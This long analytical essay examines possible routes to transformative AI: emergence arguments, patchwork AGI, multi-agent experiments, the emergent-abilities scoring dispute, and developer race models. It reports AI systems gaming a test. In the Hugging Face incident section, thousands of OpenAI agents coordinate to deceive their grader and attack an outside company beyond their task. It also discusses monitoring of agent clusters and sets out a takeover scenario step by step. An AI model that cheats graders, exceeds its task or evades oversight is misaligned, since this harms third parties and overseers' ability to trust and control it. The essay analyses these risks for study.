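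Yudkowsky objected to the word "emergence" in his August 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. Everything larger than a quark arises from interactions among smaller things, so calling a market crash emergent explains almost nothing about it. A forecast that intelligence will emerge from a network has the same problem. Unless the forecaster can name the interactions that would produce intelligence, nobody can work out how big the network must be or what would prevent intelligence from arising.

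*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that the word "emergence" is informative because it means that a property of the whole depends on interactions among parts that lack it. *Emergence Spirals* proposes measurable versions of the concept. Both defences are reasonable, but a forecast that intelligence will emerge from a network of machines still needs to explain the mechanism.

Bostrom was also sceptical in *Superintelligence*. He thought better networks could gradually make humanity as a whole more capable, but he saw little reason to expect the internet to become intelligent by accident, given how hard engineers find it to build machine intelligence on purpose. He considered another version more plausible, in which many people spend years improving search, data formats, software agents and the rules by which those agents interact, until one last addition makes the whole system much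 more intelligent. He noted that this version is hard to distinguish from ordinary AI development.

Wiring parts together does not by itself enable a network to learn. A million telephones can form about 500 billion different pairs, but no call makes the next one any better. To learn, a system also needs parts that can change, a measure of how well it did, and a way to work out which parts to change as a result. When developers train a neural network, an algorithm works this out by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. In animals, evolution shaped the rules by which connections change.

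Whether a system has a goal does not depend on how many parts it has. A thermostat has far fewer parts than the telephone network, but it comes closer to having a goal because it compares the temperature with a setting and acts on the difference.

These objections are strong against Clarke's telephones but much weaker when each part of the network is a trained model that can already follow instructions, correct its mistakes and ask for help.

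### When the parts are already capable

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future of "Comprehensive AI Services". He expected superintelligent abilities to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. Some services would design and improve others, so AI research could speed up without any single system rewriting itself. The whole collection could develop without anyone planning it, even though someone would order each service.

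The AI market only partly matches Drexler's account. Developers sell AI as a service, and companies combine several models in one product. But Drexler emphasised services with narrower tasks, whereas the same general-purpose model now writes code, drafts contracts and answers medical questions.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), builds on Drexler's idea. It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

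In one example, a network of AI agents produces a financial report. One agent takes the request and divides it up. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs the code that analyses them. The first agent then combines the results. None of these agents could have produced the report alone, because each lacks a skill or tool that another has. A network that could do this across enough fields would count as AGI even if nobody had set out to build one.

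The reason to expect AGI to arise this way is mainly economic. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and developers have an incentive to supply specialized ones. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as agents accumulate skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a program that is much better at assigning tasks to the right agents. If a network of agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

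They point out that no single model is good at everything, and that most models could not handle software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours. The three-hour figure quickly became outdated. By May 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that one model could handle tasks of 16 hours or more. The faster single models improve, the less time there is for a patchwork to reach general ability first. Better models also make better parts for the patchwork, so this route remains possible, but a long period in which only the group has general ability becomes less likely.

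### What a patchwork would need

Agents must first be able to find and understand one another. Standard protocols for this now exist, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which connects agents directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as better agents.

The agents must also differ in some useful way. Human organisations gain from having members who work in parallel and who have different skills. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much a group of identical language models can gain from differences in skill, even if each starts with different instructions. Identical models can, however, understand one another easily, and Tomašev and colleagues expect them to have fewer conflicting aims.

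If a general model does a job for $5 and a specialist does it for $1, delegating saves money only if finding the specialist, explaining the job and checking the result cost less than $4 in total. Checking is hard to skip because errors accumulate. If a job passes through 20 agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job comes out right only about 36% of the time. Checks that catch and repair half the errors raise this to about 60%.

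The network also needs a shared memory, because an agent that starts each job with no record of previous ones can't build on what others learned.

Finally, the agents need a reason to contribute, such as payment, an owner's instruction or a shared task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a market could favor less careful agents, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive than its competitors. They propose certificates that let safe agents charge more, limits on contact with the outside world, and automatic controls that slow or stop trading when activity looks abnormal.

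### Experiments with groups of language models

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether groups of 24 to 200 language model agents could agree on a convention without a leader (*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, 2024; journal version 2025). In each round, two agents each chose a name from the same list without consulting each other. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and knew nothing about the rest of the group.

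The groups still settled on a shared name. Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference among them, so the bias came from the interactions. A small minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention.

Critics replied that the models might be repeating what they had read about this well-known game, and that its rules made agreement trivial, because an agent keeps a word that has just produced a match. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how models behave in a standard setting, and that triviality would not explain the collective bias or the tipping points. I find this convincing. The experiment shows that a group can acquire a property that nobody gave it, but it doesn't show that a group can solve a problem, which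 is very different from agreeing on a name.

Such behaviour may also be predictable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes recent work that forecasts a population's behaviour from measurements of one agent. According to the paper, this is easier than with people because a model given the same prompt behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the group. So far the work covers simple responses, such as how readily an agent follows a majority. If the method also worked for complicated tasks, developers could test for group behaviour before connecting the agents.

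In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl tried to measure whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so to succeed they have to behave differently from one another.

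Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. Imagine a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one switch tells you nothing about the lamp, while knowing both tells you everything. Measured in bits, each switch provides 0 and the pair provides 1, so the synergy is 1. One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the group's total error:

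synergy score = information that the total error gives about the next total error − sum of the information that each member's guess gives about it

A positive score means the behaviour of the whole is more predictable than the separate guesses can explain. The score can be negative even if there is some synergy, because information that several members share gets subtracted several times.

Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1, 200 for each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Synergy appeared with all three prompts, but only the third led the agents to take on distinct, stable roles that served the common goal.

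The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many games. On the first version of the test, the pooled result was extremely strong, but only about 3.5% of individual games gave a significant result, no more than chance would produce. The three prompts led to similar success rates. Synergy predicted success only when the agents were also well aligned with one another. Each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, so going from three members to fifteen cut them by almost two-thirds.

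Riedl did not test whether a group beats one agent working alone, and he warns against treating synergy as a sign of consciousness. His method answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because it turns "more than the sum of its parts" into a claim that a test can disprove. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes making such tests the standard for all claims of emergence in AI. These tests can show that a group's members depend on one another in a particular way, but not why they do.

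### Moltbook

The largest public test of this idea began by accident when Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity".

People did much of this. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

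In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) estimated how much of the activity was directed by people. Most of the agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at a fairly steady rhythm. A person who tells an agent to post breaks that rhythm. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, and counted a value under 0.5 as autonomous and a value over 1 as human-influenced.

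| Pattern of posting | Share of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts |
|---|---|
| Regular, probably autonomous | 15.3% |
| In between | 29.9% |
| Irregular, probably human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li also traced six phenomena that had spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four closely coordinated accounts produced 32% of all comments.

The method can mislead because an agent might post irregularly due to technical faults or the way its owner set it up. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, far more than in the whole sample. But every agent needed its owner to return, so this may only show that the irregular agents had more attentive owners. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public posts alone cannot settle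 how much people were prompting the agents.

Even the regular agents were not independent in any strong sense. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts about machine consciousness every four hours may be doing what its owner asked.

The shape of the network is no better as evidence of a mind. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that fewer than three steps separated the average pair of agents, much as in human social networks, but short paths like these arise in many kinds of network. The conversations were shallow, with 93.8% of comments in Li's data replying directly to a post rather than to another comment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly changed through taking part and that none gained lasting influence.

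By April the forum had more than two million agents, and Li, Li and colleagues used it to test the agents' collective ability directly. They added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, which posted problems and left the others to respond. The hardest problems came from sources such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. For others, agents had to combine facts from several posts, and for the easiest they only had to continue a count.

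The forum failed at every level. Its answers to the hard questions were much worse than those of a single frontier model, and most posts got no reply, even in the counting task. When agents did reply to the posts with scattered facts, they often combined the facts correctly, so they had the ability but little reason to use it on somebody else's problem. Moltbook's millions of members could communicate but had no common task. Its failure is good evidence that size alone is not enough, but little evidence about how a network whose members share a goal would perform.

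### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI unintentionally created such a network in July 2026, when it gave tens of thousands of agents the hacking test that led to the break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for other agents on a shared internal system.

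METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days, or around 58 each. By comparison, the agents in Li's sample on Moltbook averaged about 12 posts and comments each in two weeks.

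About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway, mostly because they expected the information to help them and their "peers" deceive the program they thought would grade them.

The agents developed a division of labour that nobody had assigned. One agent that had inherited its predecessor's notes sent out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and some recipients passed parts of the work to others. The agents also adopted rules for claiming ownership of shared resources and for vetoing one another's plans. Personal mailboxes seem to have appeared twice independently before the practice spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at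 least 19 began signing their messages in a way others could verify. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information.

The cooperation often went wrong too. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead. Others overwrote one another's work. The whole effort also rested on a mistake that spread through the group. Within hours, the agents had found a way to get full marks, but they did not use it because they assumed that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers. It did not, and more than a thousand agents worked under this false assumption for days.

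### New ability or unplanned cooperation

OpenAI did not plan the cooperation, which happened repeatedly. Agents had been setting up improvised message boards during training since at least May. In early July their traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July. By 8 July, agents in a new set of tests had started again. However, one researcher told METR that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate, so OpenAI may have unintentionally taught them part of this behaviour.

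METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In one respect this is almost true by definition, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and so can never find out what happens next. Several agents arranged for information to reach the others after they themselves had stopped. By the strict definition, that is a collective ability, although a narrow one.

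The evidence is weaker for the other milestones. Nobody tested how far a single agent would get with the same total computing time. METR admits that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never achieved their main goal during the period METR studied. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and they suspect this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

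The evidence that the group became a single agent with its own goals is mixed. The project outlasted some of its members, as a new coordinator replaced an old one. But the shared goal came from the test, which gave all the agents the same kind of task and the same reason to cheat. Activity fell sharply after a large batch of agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running on 12 July. By the removal test described earlier, this looks more like a temporary alliance than a new agent, although the attack had also found nothing useful by then.

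The incident answers one of the objections to a patchwork. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, which shows that nearly identical agents can divide up work when they have different information and different amounts of time left. It also shows how easily a developer can watch individual agents and miss what the group is doing. OpenAI investigated the outage but still restarted its tests three days after it happened. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. On the busiest board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages within three hours, and such a monitor could have caught this days before the attack.

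One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. I think it is a stronger warning about control than about this route to transformative AI. The agents were dangerous together because each was already very capable, and that capability came from an expensive training run at a frontier developer. For a network to reach transformative AI first, its members would have to gain more from working together than developers gain from training the next model. No experiment has measured a gain that large. One is most likely to appear at a developer that runs thousands of copies of its best model at once, probably before anyone outside could see it.

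## Capabilities that appear unplanned in training

A developer trains a model to improve on a chosen measure, such as how well it predicts text or how many tasks it completes. The model may also acquire any other ability that raises its score. On this route to transformative AI, one of these abilities turns out to be much more powerful than the developer planned.

### How training produces abilities nobody asked for

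A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. Nobody tells the model to learn arithmetic, but the text contains sums, and a model that can add will continue "347 + 285 =" better than one that can't. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. This strengthens whatever behavior led to the reward, including shortcuts, so a model can learn to cheat from exercises meant to teach it programming.

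Developers usually watch the average error over all the text, which can hide a new ability. Suppose sums make up one in every 10,000 pieces of text, and the average error is 2. If the model learns to add and its error on sums falls from 2 to 0.1, the overall average falls only to 1.9998, a change too small for an engineer to notice on the graph.

An unplanned ability may be unintended (the developer was not aiming for it), unpredicted (nobody forecast when it would arrive or how strong it would be) or unnoticed (the model has it but nobody has found it yet). Developers can predict an ability they do not intend. For example, anyone who trains a model to repair software should expect it to get better at breaking into software too. Developers can also intend an ability and be surprised by how soon it arrives.

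An ability can go unnoticed even in a famous model. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, but researchers did not report until 2022 that models in this family reason much better when told to think step by step. Unnoticed abilities are the most worrying kind because nobody takes precautions against them.

### Sudden jumps and the dispute over scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, mostly three-digit sums, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better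 than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives an example of experts misreading a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected a flaw in the model's basic design and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same kind of design and about eight times as much compute. A model's failure at one scale is therefore weak evidence that a larger one will fail too.

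Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it scores only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent of one another:

chance of success = p^L

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 10 steps | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
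|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the success rate on a 10-step task jumps from 11% to 60%, while the average number of mistakes falls only from 2 to 0.5. The jump looks even larger on a small test, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each question will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten and so appear to have no ability.

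Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct digits, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

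Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that on six of the tasks, the probability a model gave to the right answer was already improving while its score stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the score would jump.

The formula is also only approximate, because real mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model might know the method for 80% of the problems and get every step of those right, but get every step of the others wrong. Its accuracy per step and its success rate would both be 80%, whereas the formula gives a success rate of 11%. A forecast of success based on average accuracy per step can therefore be badly wrong.

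### Evidence that some jumps are real

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams. They measured both whether each model chose the correct answer and how much probability it gave that answer. Both measures began to improve only once the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. Developers can forecast that error fairly well, so knowing the threshold would help them predict when the next model will cross it. But someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it.

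*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including the length of the words a model produces and the range of its vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. It attributes these changes to a real reorganisation inside the model. The models were small, so the result shows that such changes can happen but not that they explain the jumps in frontier models.

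The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for possible jumps in BIG-Bench. Roughly, the score is:

emergence score = total gain from worst to best ÷ typical change between neighbouring model sizes

In the survey's example, accuracy goes from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 90%. Dividing the total gain of 85 points by the median change of 10 points gives a score of 8.5. A steady climb from 5% to 90% would score 3, but scores on this measure run into the hundreds on BIG-Bench, so a jump that most people would call sudden can still get a relatively low score.

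People worried about safety often care about the all-or-nothing result, because a burglar who gets through nine of ten locks has stolen nothing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute depends on what counts as mastering a task as well as on the mathematics of the score. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, successful attacks still jump, but someone who tracks the separate steps can see the jump coming. An attacker who can retry also benefits earlier than a single-attempt test suggests, since ten independent attempts, each with a chance of about 11%, succeed at least once about 68% of the time.

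A smooth curve helps predict a capability only if someone has already thought of the task, built a test for it and measured smaller models. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, therefore went well beyond the evidence when it announced the 2023 result under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

### What researchers can now predict

Forecasting total error is much easier than forecasting a particular ability. One reason, which Schaeffer and other researchers gave in 2024, is that a model can become more likely to give the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still choose a wrong one. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 30% while that of one wrong answer rises from 25% to 35%, the score stays at zero. A forecaster also has to predict the probabilities the model will give the wrong answers.

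Another 2024 paper, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, offers a partial solution. Snell and colleagues trained smaller models further on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale than usual. In the best cases, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, the method gives about ten months' warning, and it covers only abilities that someone has chosen to check.

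Later research has not removed the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that sudden abilities, noisy scores and varied training methods often break the trends. Training after the text-prediction stage can bring out abilities a model already has, so models with similar compute can perform very differently. The paper therefore estimates the best performance a given amount of compute can reach instead of the average. This is more useful for safety, because a precaution designed for the average model will fail against an unusually good one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) shows that researchers are still looking for better measures to forecast from. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

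### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, largely because of this ability.

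Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's hacking skills as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Outsiders cannot check either claim because the training data is private. But Anthropic did deliberately train the model to write software, and finding flaws takes many of the same skills whether the goal is to repair or exploit them.

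The ability was therefore unintended only in a weak sense, and its general direction was not a surprise. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, called Mythos Preview "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Extending the trend would have predicted a model this good around November rather than April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI drew the trend line afterwards, so these figures do not show that the developers' own forecasts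 were wrong by as much.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had funded a search with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

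The scoring formula would produce roughly this difference, since exploiting a flaw usually takes a long chain of correct steps. But all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos Preview also made a big jump on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each of 16 stages of an attack.

### How soon Anthropic noticed

Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be very capable. Before allowing wide internal use, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

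The review missed some important problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. Long tasks on real networks were hard to reproduce in a short review. Tests of an unfinished model can also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much better.

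Anthropic also struggled to measure the model's general ability, because most of its tests had become too easy. Its index of overall capability suggests that progress in the period leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. Anthropic attributes the gain to human research, with little help from AI, but has kept the details secret.

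An unexpected jump in AI research ability would be more serious than one in hacking, because it could speed up work on the next model. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company thinks this less than doubles the pace of research, which also depends on compute, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much extra productivity. If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply:

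exponent = ln(2) / ln(40) ≈ 0.19

increase in pace = 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3 times

This modest gain is based on staff estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In the first weeks, staff also credited the model with several major discoveries that turned out to be smaller than they had thought. People can therefore overestimate a new model's capabilities as well as overlook them.

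### Gwern's story of an accidental takeover

The most detailed scenario for this route is a short story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, starts an experiment to satisfy a reviewer and goes out drinking. The run stays below an international reporting limit of 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is roughly a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, and a rule like California's would not cover the run either.

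In one scenario, a model in training starts solving a whole class of tasks in a new way at three in the morning, when nobody is monitoring it and the graphs show only a small bump. The model now represents itself as an agent in the world, and it has read stories about a villainous AI called Clippy. It reasons that if it were Clippy, it could seize the computers that calculate its reward and set the reward as high as it liked. That reward would be so large that even a tiny chance of getting it outweighs all other considerations. The model therefore begins to act as Clippy would, and each step makes it more confident that it is Clippy.

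| Step in the story | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary run stays below the reporting limit | Observed, and routine |
| A sudden internal change goes unnoticed | Partly observed: abrupt changes in small models, missed behaviour in large ones |
| The model manipulates its score | Observed, including by OpenAI's agents in July |
| The model adopts a lasting goal of taking over the world | Not observed |
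| It reaches real systems through weak security | Observed during tests |
| It copies its own weights to an outside computer | No developer has reported this |
| It steals cryptocurrency and rents more chips | Theft observed only in simulation |
| It finds an unknown flaw in a major operating system | Observed in authorised tests |
| It spreads to about a billion devices and turns people against one another | Not observed |
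| It trains a far better successor on those devices within days | Implausible |
| It wipes out humanity within about a month, using nanomachines | Implausible |

Evidence so far supports several of the early steps. In one set of tests, a setup mistake gave Claude access to the real internet without Anthropic or its partner knowing. Claude reached real systems while looking for a way to complete its exercise, and Anthropic found the mistake only through later monitoring. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at every theft Anthropic tested in a simulation based on real attacks on blockchain contracts.

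The most important missing step is a lasting goal that would give a model reason to plan a takeover. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) finds no reason to believe that Mythos Preview consistently pursues dangerous goals. OpenAI's agents cheated to pass the test they were given, and their effort faded after many of them stopped running. A model that breaks rules to finish its current task can do real damage, but it has no reason to plan a takeover that continues after the task ends.

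The successor is implausible because training it over home connections would take too long. Even if DiLoCo cut communication 500-fold, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would still take about ten years to train this way. In the story, Clippy trains a far larger model in days using a better training method it invented, which Gwern does not describe. The nanomachines depend on a similar invention, and even a superhuman designer would need time to build and test them.

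In the story, a one-day experiment overtakes much larger models that other people have already built, through luck and a better design that emerges during the run. That could happen, but if an ordinary run can produce such a design, bigger and better-funded projects would probably find something similar at about the same time or earlier.

### Why this differs from AI that nobody sought

GPT-3, PaLM and Mythos Preview all came from organisations that were trying to make models more generally capable. The same is true in Gwern's fictional story, where the researcher does not intend the outcome but his employer, MoogleBook, is pursuing general AI. MoogleBook trains its model on a huge variety of tasks because it wants agents that can do anything it asks.

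Training produces an extra ability only when that ability improves the model's score. Learning chemistry does not help a model win at chess, so training it only on chess is unlikely to teach it chemistry. Varied training is therefore much more likely than narrow training to produce broad ability. Training a frontier model on a huge range of tasks costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations would pay that much unless they wanted a general system.

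Unplanned transformative AI is therefore plausible if "unplanned" means that a frontier developer gets it sooner than expected, or in a form that its tests do not cover. The developer would have security staff and some experience with dangerous models, but might have planned its precautions for a system it expected a year later. The evidence is much weaker for transformative AI arising in a project with no interest in general intelligence, where nobody would be testing for it. That would become more likely if training a general system became very cheap, for example through the kind of brain-like method that Byrnes expects, because researchers with a much narrower aim might then train one by accident.

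## Open competition between developers, compared with a single project

Frontier developers already compete openly, so this route doesn't depend on a secret laboratory, a lucky discovery or an accident. Each company decides what to build and how carefully to build it, and transformative AI results from many such decisions, without anyone choosing when it arrives. Competition may make developers less careful, and it could harm people even if no developer ever wins. The remedy usually proposed is a single coordinated project, which has its own dangers.

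### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of developers who cut safety to get ahead. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

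Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. When µ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

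Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. With n teams, the result depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ (e × n) |
| Only its own capability, x | x ÷ (e × n − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | For the best team, its lead over the second-best ÷ e |

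The first formula balances the gain from cutting safety against the loss. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives s = µ/(en).

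In an example with two fully hostile teams (e = 1) and µ = 1, team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, A wins, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own, A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25, so A still wins, but the risk is 60%. If both know both capabilities, A chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which is its lead over B, and the risk rises to 70%. If A chose a higher level, B could win by taking almost no precautions. B would accept that gamble because it considers A's success no better than a disaster.

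Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ still at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that is unlikely to win has less reason to worry about the risk it would add by winning. But extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely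 weak.

Surprisingly, risk in this model is always lowest when developers know nobody's capability, including their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were effectively in that position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their AI systems constantly and can see many of their rivals' scores, which puts them closer to the riskier cases.

### What later models change

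Both teams in the example would gain if they could agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) writes a team's expected payoff in this model as:

expected payoff = average safety × [1/n + (1 − e) × (n − 1)/n]

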